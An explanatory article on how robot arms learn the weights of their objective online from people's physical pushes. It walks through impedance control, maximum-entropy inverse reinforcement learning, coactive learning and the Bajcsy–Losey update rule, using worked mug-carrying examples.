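# Learning robot objectives online from physical human corrections

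## What a robot can learn from a push

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot arm changes the objective behind its movements because a person has pushed, pulled or twisted it partway through a task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. An arm is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, but it carries the mug too high. The person sees that the mug would break if it slipped, so she presses the arm down towards the table.

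Suppose a person pushes down on a robot arm because it is carrying a mug too high. A stiff arm resists her because its controller treats the push as a disturbance and holds the planned path. A compliant arm yields to the push but returns to its original height when she lets go, so she has to keep pressing until the mug is set down. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the arm should instead treat the push as evidence that its objective was wrong, change the objective, and carry the mug low for the rest of the trip without further help.

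### Why a compliant arm goes back

Yielding and then returning is the normal behaviour of arms that work near people. It comes from impedance control, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call the most prevalent approach to physical contact between people and robots. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. This lets a robot be soft under a push and stiff when it has to apply force, as the review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) puts it. In the simple form that Losey and colleagues ran on their own arm, the motor command is

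u = K (q* − q) + B (v* − v)

Here q is the arm's current joint position and q* is its planned position at that moment; v and v* are the matching velocities. K is the stiffness of the spring, which pulls harder the further the arm strays from the plan. B is the damping, which resists differences between v and v* and keeps the arm from bouncing. As a rough example, if the spring's stiffness at the mug is 200 newtons per metre, holding the mug 10 centimetres below its planned height takes a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms.

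When the person lets go, the stretched spring pulls the arm back toward the planned path, and the arm can settle only where q equals q*. The planner that produces q* receives no information about the push, so the plan stays the same however often she repeats it.

This takes effort from the person. *A Null Space Compliance Approach for Maintaining Safety and Tracking Performance* (2025) includes a comparison run with a classical impedance controller, in which the force needed to hold the tool in place roughly tripled, to a maximum of 60 newtons, during an interaction of only about three seconds. The force could have kept rising for as long as the user held the tool. Based on the equation, it probably rose because the planned position kept moving while the tool was held still, which stretched the spring.

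Most robots that learn from pushes still resist them like a spring, but change the path the spring pulls them toward. Losey and colleagues wanted some resistance because it helps the person judge what path the arm is now planning and whether it needs another correction. If their arm had replanned at every instant from wherever she had put it, she would have felt nothing pushing back and could not easily have judged either. A more recent experimental arm, in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), yields for as long as the person applies force, then plans a new path from the corrected position to the closest viable goal, so it does not return to the old path. But an arm can replan from a new position without changing its objective, and an arm whose objective still favors high paths may well plan another one.

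### How an objective picks a path

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of positions that the arm plans or follows from start to goal. A feature is some measurable aspect of the task, such as closeness to the table or how upright the cup is. Adding up a feature over every position in the trajectory gives its feature count, Φ(ξ). The objective, or reward function, multiplies each feature count by a weight and sums the results:

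R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights θ set how much each feature matters, and the robot plans the trajectory with the highest score. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's effort, so the robot scores lower when someone has to push it through a task.

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. The mug starts on a shelf 60 centimetres above the table, and its destination is on the table, 80 centimetres to the side. The direct path is a straight slope one metre long. The low path drops to table height and then slides across, a distance of 1.4 metres. Closeness to the table runs from 0 at shelf height to 1 at table height, and is measured at four points on each path. The points on the direct path are evenly spaced, so the values are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which total 2. On the low path they are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3. The second feature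 is the distance travelled, and its weight is −1 because shorter is better.

| Path | Closeness count | Travel count | R if θ = (0, −1) | R if θ = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 1.0 | **−1.0** | 1.0 |
| Low | 3.0 | 1.4 | −1.4 | **1.6** |

The robot chooses the direct path when closeness has no weight and the low path when the weight is 1. The choice switches at 0.4, where the extra closeness exactly offsets the extra travel. The robot can therefore change its behavior by moving this one weight past 0.4, without storing a new path.

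Changing a feature's weight is more practical than storing a corrected path, because the weight applies wherever the feature appears, while the path is good for only one trip. Losey and colleagues give the example of an arm that, after someone corrects it towards one table, also moves closer to a second table without any instruction about that table.

### Working back from behaviour to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the planning problem by finding the weights from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where it helps. A good driver trades off many things at once, and the trade-off may be difficult to write down, but one can watch the driver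 and assume that she is maximising a weighted sum of known features. The linear objective above has the same form.

The problem has no unique answer. If the only evidence is that someone prefers the low path, then a closeness weight of 0.5 explains it, and so does 5. Setting every weight to zero also explains it, in a useless way, since both paths then score nothing and neither beats the other. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out this degenerate solution. They were also concerned that real people are not optimal, and that one odd choice can leave a method that expects perfection with no sensible weights at all. Their remedy was a probability for every path:

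P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available paths ξ′. Better paths are exponentially more likely, equally good ones are equally likely, and bad ones still occur occasionally. Researchers call a person who behaves this way noisily rational.

The mug example has only two paths. If the person's true weights are (1, −1), the formula gives her a 65% chance of choosing the low one. If they are (0, −1), the chance is 40%. A robot that began with even odds between these two hypotheses and then saw her choose the low path should now assign the first a probability of about 62%. This shift is modest for one observation, and its size depends on how reliable people are assumed to be. Multiplying the first set of weights by five raises the chance of the low path from 65% to 95%, although the ranking of the paths stays the same.

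Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from the drivers of 25 Pittsburgh taxis, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the route the model rated most likely shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for predicting the fastest route. Other learning methods came within one to four points of the model, so accuracy is only part of the case for it. The model is also convenient because it assigns a definite strength to the evidence from any observed choice.

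Bajcsy and colleagues applied the same idea to pushes. In their model, a person is more likely to apply a given force the better the task will go as a result, judged by her own weights and assuming the robot acts well from then on. Losey and colleagues note that the older view, which treats a push as a random disturbance, amounts to assuming that every force is equally likely whatever the person wants, so a push can't be evidence for one set of weights over another. An arm that only yields and an arm that learns can have the same spring, planner and list of features, but the learning arm treats the push as evidence of what the person wants. The full calculation is too slow to run on a moving arm, so the 2017 algorithm uses an approximation.

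### Corrections and demonstrations

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning begins with demonstrations, which are complete examples of the task. In a kinesthetic demonstration, the person moves a passive robot arm through the whole motion by hand. The learner can reasonably treat a demonstration as close to the best the person knows how to do.

A physical correction may not show the robot what a person wants most, because it starts from whatever the robot was doing and stops when the person has had enough. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, stress that the corrected motion may be only an acceptable recovery, which the person prefers to what the robot was about to do but would not choose freely. Suppose a person pushes a mug the robot is holding from 40 centimetres above the table down to 25. The robot has good grounds to conclude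 that she prefers 25 to 40, but she may have wanted 10 and got tired of pushing against the arm's spring-like resistance.

When a person corrects a robot, the robot can compare the correction with the exact plan she rejected, which a demonstration alone doesn't allow. The correction also shows when she decided to step in. It takes less effort than a demonstration, because she can leave alone the parts of the motion that were fine.

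In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the robot learns offline. The person demonstrates, the robot computes, and its next attempt is better. Several earlier methods that learned from corrections also improved only the next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to improve the current attempt, while it was still carrying the mug. This leaves very little time for computing. Losey and colleagues put the limit somewhere between milliseconds and seconds, and reported that the solvers then available for this kind of problem could not solve even a toy version exactly within one second. Learning during the task also means that a wrong update immediately affects how the arm moves next to a person, though that person is well placed to push it again.

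### The assumption behind it

The 2017 paper's premise is that "because pHRI [physical human-robot interaction] is intentional, it is also informative". When someone has to step in, Bajcsy and colleagues infer that the robot's objective was not quite right. The later paper says more cautiously that such interactions are *often* intentional.

Their experiments do little to settle how often contact is deliberate. The researchers chose the correct objective themselves, showed participants the desired motion, and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. This is a sensible way to test whether an arm can learn from deliberate corrections, but the instructions made the contacts deliberate, so the results can't show what share would be deliberate in a real kitchen. Wang and Fitzgerald add that the decision to intervene is subjective and does not always match whether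 the robot is succeeding or failing. For example, a nervous person may grab an arm that was doing fine.

Some contact is accidental, such as an elbow or a hip bumping the robot in passing. Researchers in other parts of robotics have worked on this problem for safety reasons. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the robot detects a contact, recognises what kind it is and only then reacts. The recognition step can include sorting intentional contacts from unintentional ones. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) reports a system that does this sorting with a recurrent neural network, even when the robot's job already involves touching things. The learning algorithm as Losey and colleagues write it has no such step, so a bump from an elbow would change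 the weights just as a push from a hand does. Filtering out accidental bumps before the robot learns from them seems an obvious precaution, but it would not help the robot work out what a deliberate push was for.

It is hard to work out what a person means by a push because people are clumsy with robot arms, and even a skilled push changes several things at once. Pressing a mug towards the table may also tilt it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person dragging an arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm further from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and any of these could be what the person meant. A robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong explanation. Ngui and colleagues also point to preferences that no push can convey. For example, if someone wants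 a cup on the table kept away from the laptop beside it, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between the cup and the laptop.

A problem remains when a person pushes the robot for a reason that it has no feature for. Suppose she presses the arm down because it is blocking her view of the television. The robot in the worked example has only two features, closeness to the table and distance travelled, so it can only attribute her push to those. It increases the weight on closeness, and the arm drops out of her line of sight as she wanted. The next day the arm still comes in low, although the television is off and the arm could now hit a candle on the table. Bajcsy and colleagues took the list of features as given; methods for detecting that the list is too short came later.

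## Two earlier methods: reshaping the path and learning between attempts

Bajcsy and colleagues drew on two lines of work, each of which solves part of the mug problem. In the first, the robot reshapes its planned path as soon as someone pushes it, but its objective stays the same. In the second, the robot changes the weights in its objective, but only between attempts.

### Bending the path ahead

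Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, kept the spring and damper of impedance control but let a push bend the next stretch of the plan as well. Losey and colleagues later wrote the idea in a compact form:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned trajectory, written as a list of waypoints, and ξ_h is the trajectory the robot infers the person intended. U_h is a list of the same length that holds the person's force at the waypoint where she pushed and zero elsewhere. μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A sets the shape of the bend, and its inverse turns a force at one waypoint into movement at many.

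A small example shows why the push spreads. Take three movable waypoints between two fixed ends, and let

A = [[2, −1, 0], [−1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 2]]

If the waypoints move by d₁, d₂ and d₃, then d·Ad equals d₁² + (d₂ − d₁)² + (d₃ − d₂)² + d₃², the sum of the squared differences between neighbours' movements, where the fixed ends move by zero. The sum is small when neighbouring waypoints move together. The formula for ξ_h gives the bend that best balances keeping this sum small against moving with the push.

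With μ = 1, a unit push on the middle waypoint moves the three waypoints by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which is the middle column of A⁻¹. This bend has a penalty of 1 under A, compared with 2 for moving the middle waypoint alone by 1. A unit push on the first waypoint moves the three by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first waypoint moves less than the middle one did because it is next to a fixed end, and the effect fades towards the far end. If A were the identity matrix, only the pushed waypoint would move, and the path would have a spike in it.

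In the 2017 version, the matrix penalised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's own reaching movements keep jerk low. This version assumed the person would keep pushing with the same force, whereas the later formula counts the push at only one waypoint. It also kept position and velocity unchanged at both ends of the bend so that the person would feel no sudden jump in force. In the experiment, the bend covered the next 1.25 seconds of the path and left the rest of the original plan unchanged. The robot recomputed the bend a thousand times a second, so a longer push made a bigger bend. Losey and O'Malley ignored forces below a threshold so that light accidental contact would not bend the path.

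Ten people tried this on the OpenWrist, a robotic exoskeleton for wrist rehabilitation. The robot steered a cursor around a circle on a screen, and the circle ran through two obstacles that the robot had no information about. Participants had to push the cursor clear of the obstacles and otherwise keep to the circle. Each person used impedance control with and without path bending. With each controller, they practised for 50 laps and then did 15 more, of which the researchers analysed the last ten.

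Path bending cut the average torque people applied from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres and the share of time they spent pushing from 58% to 21%, reductions much too large to be due to chance. The movement was also smoother. But the cursor touched an obstacle 1.4% of the time instead of 0.7%, and away from the obstacles it strayed further from the circle (0.027 radians against 0.016). Neither of these differences was statistically significant, though a study of ten people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy. The plan always reverted to the circle, so the robot headed for the same two obstacles on every lap, and people still had to push it away on the 65th.

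### Learning the whole path from a push

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, prevented this return to the old path. A designer describes the path with a few parameters, and each push changes them, which reshapes the rest of the path. Each parameter changes in proportion to how far raising it would move the arm's current target in the direction of the push. The robot follows the new path with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances tracking error against motor effort.

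One of their simulations used a circular stirring motion, with parameters for the radius and the centre. Suppose the arm is at the right-hand edge of the circle and someone pushes it further right. Either a larger radius or a centre further right would move the target that way, so the robot increases the radius and shifts the centre right. If she later pushes the arm outward by the same amount at the left-hand edge, the radius increases again but the centre moves back. The robot needs both pushes to learn that she wanted a wider circle.

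The method is fast because it does not replan. In the stirring simulation, each update took 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for a robot that learned an objective and replanned, and the two ended with similar errors. Losey and O'Malley concede that for tasks with only two or three features, replanning is quick enough to run during the task, so the extra speed may not matter.

Twelve people then compared three robots on the OpenWrist. The first gave way when pushed but kept its old path, the second bent its path locally, and the third used the new method. Each participant did three tasks. The robot's starting path was far off in the first, slightly off in the second, and correct but wrongly timed in the third. On the first two tasks, the new method gave lower cost, less time spent pushing and smoother movement than either alternative. Results on the timing task were mixed,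 and one participant complained that changing the robot's speed was difficult. Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that the robot had learned their trajectory. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.0 for the new method, 3.0 for the robot that gave way and 2.0 for the one that bent its path.

In 2019, people also gave the path-bending robot only 1.4 out of 7 for how little effort it took to correct, against 4.9 for the robot that gave way. The 2017 result was more favorable, but the alternative then was a spring that people had to keep fighting, rather than a robot that let them take over.

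How much the 2019 robot can reuse depends on the designer's choice of parameters. If the parameters are individual waypoints, the method reduces to local bending. If they are a circle's radius and centre, the robot learns a better circle but not why the old one was wrong, and it would need that reason if someone swapped the pot. If they represent features such as distance from a stove, the method comes close to learning an objective.

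### Learning from slight improvements

The second line of work began with search engines. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) imagined a user who gets the results A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D. She would apparently have preferred the order B, D, A, C, which is probably not the best possible order but is better than the one she got. In what they called coactive learning, the system proposes something, the user improves it slightly, and the system uses the improvement to make a better proposal next time. To test whether clicks reveal such improvements, they rebuilt rankings from the clicks of 16 students using Google. The rebuilt ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%.

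Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied this to robot arms. The robot samples a set of possible trajectories, scores them with its current weights and shows the user the best one in a simulator. She can accept it or click on a better one further down the list. She can also take hold of the arm itself, whose motors cancel its weight so that it moves easily, and shift one waypoint to a better place. The robot then updates its weights with a rule called the preference perceptron:

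θ_new = θ + Φ(ξ̄) − Φ(ξ)

where ξ is the trajectory the robot proposed and ξ̄ is the user's improved version. A feature gains weight if her version has more of it and loses weight if her version has less.

The mug example from the previous section shows how a partial improvement can be enough. The counts for closeness and travel were 2 and 1 on the direct path and 3 and 1.4 on the low one, and a robot with weights of (0, −1) chose the direct path. Suppose the user lowers it only partway, to a path with counts of 2.5 and 1.2. Adding the difference from the direct path, (0.5, 0.2), to the old weights gives new weights of (0.5, −0.8). The direct path now scores 0.20, the user's path 0.29 and the low path 0.38. On its next attempt the robot therefore takes the low path, which is better than the one the user showed it.

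The update also reduced the weight on travel distance, although she may have had no opinion about distance. The rule produces only a single best guess of the weights. Losey and O'Malley (2018) point out in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* that the robot has no record of how sure it should be about each weight.

### How good the improvements have to be

Coactive learning comes with a guarantee, which depends on how informative the user's feedback is. Write θ* for her true weights and ξ* for the trajectory that is best under them. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if

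θ*·Φ(ξ̄) − θ*·Φ(ξ) ≥ α [θ*·Φ(ξ*) − θ*·Φ(ξ)] − s

Each improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best trajectory. The slack s covers corrections that fall short of that or make things worse. If the mug user's true weights are (1, −1), the direct path is worth 1.0 to her, her correction 1.3 and the low path 1.6, so she closed half the gap and α is 0.5. A weaker version of the condition needs to hold only on average, which allows for clumsy corrections. The robot doesn't need to know α.

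Regret is the reward lost by following the robot's trajectory instead of the best one. After T rounds of feedback, the average regret is at most

2C‖θ*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ s

where C is the greatest length the vector of feature counts can have. The proof is short. It starts from weights of zero and looks at what each correction adds to them, Δ = Φ(ξ̄) − Φ(ξ).

The robot proposed the trajectory that scored highest under its current weights, so θ·Δ can't be positive. Each correction therefore adds at most ‖Δ‖² to the squared length of θ. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most 2C, the length of θ after T corrections is at most 2C√T.

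The dot product of the learned weights with the true ones equals the sum of θ*·Δ over all the corrections, which is the total improvement the user has made by her own standards. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2C√T‖θ*‖. Since each improvement is at least α times the regret in that round, minus the slack, the total regret can't grow much faster than √T. Dividing by αT gives the bound.

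If the slack is zero, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The bound is twice as large for a user who closes only half the gap each time as for one who demonstrates the best trajectory, but it shrinks at the same rate. Persistent bias is more serious, because the slack term never shrinks if the user errs in the same direction every time. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no coactive learning algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. In their worst case, each situation involves a new feature, so earlier feedback doesn't help. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), a more general treatment, gives the same worst-case rate for coactive learning.

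The bound does little to predict how many corrections a real user will need. With the mug's numbers and no slack, it is about 18.7/√T, while the worst of the three paths loses only 0.6. The bound doesn't fall below that loss until about 970 rounds. Replacing 2C in the proof with the largest difference between any two of these paths tightens the bound and reduces this to 26 rounds.

### Trials on Baxter and PR2

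In practice the robots needed far fewer. Jain and colleagues tested the method on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, with 16 supermarket checkout tasks such as moving eggs or a knife. The features described the arm's posture, the object's motion, its distance from other objects, and whether those objects were fragile, sharp or electronic. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) added 35 household tasks on PR2, another two-armed robot, in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. To measure progress, they had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5 and did not give the ratings to the learning algorithm. The table gives the rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the rating of the best trajectory available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

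| Method | Baxter, checkout | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The third row is the most informative comparison. That learner also received user feedback, but it treated each improved trajectory as the best one possible, so it accumulated contradictory examples. It did worse than the hand-written rules on the checkout tasks. Training on similar tasks gave the coactive learner a head start on new ones, though a learner without that training eventually caught up.

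Five people also trained Baxter on ten tasks each, stopping when they were satisfied. Each task took about five and a half minutes, with about three clicks and two physical corrections. They mostly used clicks for the easier tasks and moved the arm more on the harder ones, where they had to fix a particular waypoint. Five users are too few to show much about how preferences vary. Their average ratings of their own results ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5, so at least one of them stopped well before the robot's trajectories were as good as they could be.

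### How far one correction should reach

When a user moved one waypoint, Jain and colleagues assumed that she wanted only that waypoint to change. This corresponds to using the identity matrix for A, and it leaves a spike in a smooth path. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) estimated what she probably intended for the rest of the path by finding the trajectory that passes through the corrected waypoint, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. The result depends on A, which defines closeness. The matrix in the three-waypoint example spreads the correction in straight lines to both ends of the path. The designer can instead use a bell-shaped curve and adjust its width to control how far the correction spreads. After extending the correction, the robot updated its weights with the perceptron rule.

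In simulation, corrections with a wide reach taught the robot faster in scenes with few objects. Narrow corrections worked better in cluttered scenes, where wide ones could drag the path past other objects that the person had no wish to approach or avoid. The robot then changed the weights for those objects too.

Zhang and Dragan then had 26 Berkeley students teach a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup low over a table and away from a laptop. Each student gave up to five corrections under each of two ways of interpreting them, one changing only the chosen waypoint and the other spreading the change along the path. Spreading led to better trajectories overall, though the gain was clear in one of the two test scenes and marginal in the other, which may reflect the same dependence on surroundings. The students also said that the spread-out corrections were closer to what they had in mind and that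 they had to keep correcting the robot less. In another comparison, students who chose where to correct got better results than those told to correct the point of greatest error, although they gave lower ratings to how the robot interpreted their corrections.

The researchers showed all participants the ideal trajectory beforehand, so the study tested whether the robot could recover a known answer. People with their own preferences might correct it differently. The method also needs someone to set in advance how much of the path a correction changes, although the simulations suggest that this should vary with the scene.

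Zhang and Dragan's robot combines the two approaches but still learns between attempts, because the user sees the whole planned trajectory before she corrects it. Someone who sees her mug travelling too high needs the robot to respond during that trip. With path bending alone, the mug moves lower as soon as she pushes, but the weight on closeness to the table stays at zero, so the arm soon returns to its old height and repeats the mistake on the next trip. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned the objective during the task did better than one that only bent its path. With coactive learning, the robot would carry the next mug low, but the current mug would finish its trip too high unless she held it down.

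## Updating the objective during the task

Bajcsy and colleagues combined the two earlier methods so that the arm would lower the mug during the current trip. A push bends the planned path, and the arm then compares the bent path with the original and adjusts the weights in its objective. The one-line update rule looks almost the same as the preference perceptron, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived it differently, by writing down the ideal response to a push and simplifying it until an arm could compute it in time. Losey and colleagues repeated the derivation at greater length and added simulations.

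### Pushes as evidence about a hidden objective

The ideal response comes from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. An agent takes actions that change the state of the world and earn rewards, but it receives only observations that depend on the state. It therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that belief. For the arm, the parts are as follows.

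- The state is the pair (x, θ), where x holds the arm's joint positions and velocities and θ holds the weights the person has in mind.
- The robot's action, u_r, is the torque its motors apply.
- The observation, u_h, is the torque the person applies.
- The reward at each timestep is θ·φ(x) − λ‖u_h‖². Here φ(x) gives the features at that moment, and λ sets how much the person's effort counts against the robot.

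The arm's sensors measure its state x, so the robot only needs a belief over the objective's parameters θ. If the robot knew θ as well, it could plan the right motion from the start and nobody would need to push it.

A push differs from a standard observation because it also moves the arm and lowers the reward. A robot that solved the whole problem would predict future pushes and plan around them, and it might leave part of the work to the person. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot uses a push only as information, because they did not want it to rely on people to move it.

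To interpret a push, the robot uses the noisily rational model from the first section, applied to torques instead of whole paths:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

Q is the total reward from now on, computed with θ, if the arm moves under the combined torque and then acts optimally.

The formula assumes that each push comes from someone who expects the robot to understand it immediately. A person who has found the robot slow to learn may push harder than her preference warrants, and the robot would interpret the extra force as a stronger preference. Losey and colleagues mention a more general formulation, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the robot as players in a game. The game's solution also specifies how the person should push. Their own method uses the fixed model of her behavior described above.

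### Simplifying until an arm can run it

For an arm with seven joints, x has 14 components, and each feature adds another dimension to the state. All these dimensions are continuous, so the problem can't be solved exactly while someone is pushing the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore made four approximations.

**Separating estimation from control.** The robot assumes that it will learn the true θ at the next timestep. This turns the POMDP into a QMDP, an approximation from the 1990s that splits the problem in two. To choose an action, the robot computes how well it would turn out under each candidate θ and averages the results according to its belief:

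Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

After a push, the robot multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability of that push given θ, then rescales the beliefs so they add up to one.

A QMDP robot never acts to gather information, because the method assumes that its uncertainty will resolve anyway. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person wants the mug carried low and that she doesn't mind its height. A robot that solved the full POMDP might lower the mug early in the trip to see whether she lifts it back, if the information was worth the detour. The QMDP robot takes whichever action is best on average across the two possibilities and relies on her to push it if she wants something different.

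Storing and updating a belief over continuous weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so the robot keeps only the most probable value of the weights θ, given its starting assumptions and the pushes so far. This value is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The robot plans a single trajectory, ξ_r, rather than a policy, which would give an action for every state the arm could be in. It chooses the trajectory that scores highest under its current estimate of the objective, and an impedance controller tracks it.

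The same substitution makes the evidence easier to handle. Computing Q for a push would mean working out the best future behaviour under every candidate θ. The robot instead converts the push into an intended trajectory, ξ_h, using the deformation formula from the previous section, and scores that. The 2017 paper chose the matrix A to penalise acceleration and the journal article chose it to penalise velocity; both choices spread the push smoothly along the path. The probability of a push becomes the probability of the trajectory it implies:

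P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

The penalty on effort becomes a penalty on the distance between the two trajectories, because a harder push bends the path further. People are likely to ask for trajectories that score well by their own weights and are not too far from the robot's planned trajectory. This step is a drawback for anyone who wants the robot to go slower or faster. According to both papers, handling preferences about timing would require another way of inferring the intended trajectory, or a return to policies.

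**Approximating the normaliser.** The integral in the denominator runs over every trajectory the person might have wanted, and it depends on θ, so the robot can't ignore it. Bajcsy and colleagues used Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around one point and so turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. They centred the curve on the robot's own plan and arrived at

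P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

In effect, the approximation replaces the sum over all trajectories with the score of one, the robot's plan ξ_r. A full Laplace approximation would also contain a term for the slope of the reward at ξ_r and another for its curvature. Dropping these terms makes the update simple. The slope term is zero at the robot's current estimate of θ, because ξ_r is the best trajectory under that estimate, and it grows for values of θ further away. Both terms matter less when λ is large, because trajectories close to the plan then contribute almost all of the integral. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) applied Laplace's method to demonstrations, expanding around the demonstrated actions and keeping both terms.

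### Deriving the update

The robot also needs a starting assumption about θ. Bajcsy and colleagues used a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights, θ₀, with variance α. They also assumed that pushes are independent of one another once θ is fixed, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

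The sum runs over all timesteps so far. The λ terms have gone, because the distance between the two trajectories doesn't depend on θ. The first part favours weights that put the intended trajectories as far as possible above the robot's plans, and the second part keeps θ close to where it started. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − (θ − θ₀)/α = 0

and therefore θ = θ₀ + α Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). Each new timestep adds one term to the sum, so the robot can forget the earlier ones and apply

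θ_new = θ_old + α (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This update, called "all-at-once", changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two trajectories. The constant α, which is the variance of the prior, acts as the learning rate. A large α represents low confidence in the initial weights, so each push changes them a lot.

With α = 1, this update is the preference perceptron, except that the improved trajectory comes from a force on a moving arm and the robot uses the result immediately. The derivation also covers two older responses to a push, both of which leave θ unchanged. In impedance control, the robot stays around a fixed path, and in path deformation, it adopts ξ_h as its new plan.

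### One push, step by step

At each timestep, the controller pulls the arm towards the current plan. If the person is pushing, the robot converts her force into an intended trajectory, adds up the features along that trajectory and along its own plan, and changes the weights by α times the difference. It then replans from start to goal with the new weights, and the controller pulls the arm towards the new plan.

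Suppose the robot scales its feature counts to lie between 0 and 1, and the count for closeness to the table is 0.40 along the planned path. The person presses the mug down, and the count along the intended trajectory is 0.55. With α = 2, the weight on closeness rises by 2 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.30.

How far this lowers the mug depends on the rest of the objective. Suppose the weight θ started at zero and the objective includes a penalty of (c − 0.40)² for leaving the direct path, where c is the closeness count of the path the robot chooses. The robot then maximises θc − (c − 0.40)², which gives c = 0.40 + θ/2. A weight of 0.30 gives c = 0.55, so the new plan is as low as the person indicated. I chose the numbers to produce this match, which the update rule does not guarantee. If the penalty were twice as large, the same push would bring c only to 0.475, and she would have to push again.

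The new weight also applies to places the arm has not reached yet. When the robot replans, it evaluates closeness at every point along the rest of the route, so a path that stays high over a second table now loses reward there too. Bajcsy and colleagues illustrate this with a point robot with two obstacles ahead. A push away from the first makes the robot replan a path that keeps further from both. Path deformation can't do this because it spreads a push according to position along the path and has no information about what is nearby.

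Whether the lesson carries over to the second table depends on how the designer defined the feature. It does if the feature is "distance to the nearest table" but not if it is "distance to the kitchen table." The lesson can also carry over when it shouldn't. If the person wanted the mug low only over the first table, because it stands on a stone floor, the arm will still go low over the second until she lifts the arm. The 2017 paper leaves open how and when a robot should apply learned weights to new tasks.

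### What the simplifications cost

With the approximate normaliser, the evidence from a choice does not weaken as the learned weights come to explain that choice. In the two-path example from the first section, the low path has a closeness count of 3, the direct path has 2, and the travel weight is −1. Under the exact noisily rational formula, seeing the person choose the low path pushes the closeness weight up with a strength of 0.60 when the weight is 0, 0.35 when it is 1, and 0.01 when it is 5, by which point the weight already explains her choice. Under the approximation, the strength is 1 at every weight, so the evidence always favours a larger weight and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

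The prior only weakly limits the estimate, because each further push moves it again. Ten identical pushes raise the weight ten times as much as one. In practice, the estimate stops changing only when the person stops pushing. She stops once the robot's plan is low enough for her, and the update is then zero because the intended trajectory equals the planned one.

The person may overcorrect the robot, because it updates at every timestep while she pushes. If she presses with the same force for three timesteps in the example above, the plan goes from 0.40 to 0.55, 0.70 and then 0.85, although she only wanted 0.55. The derivation treats the three readings as independent evidence, but they come from one push made for one reason. Doubling the update rate doubles the number of updates from the same push, so a designer who does this has to halve α to keep the same response.

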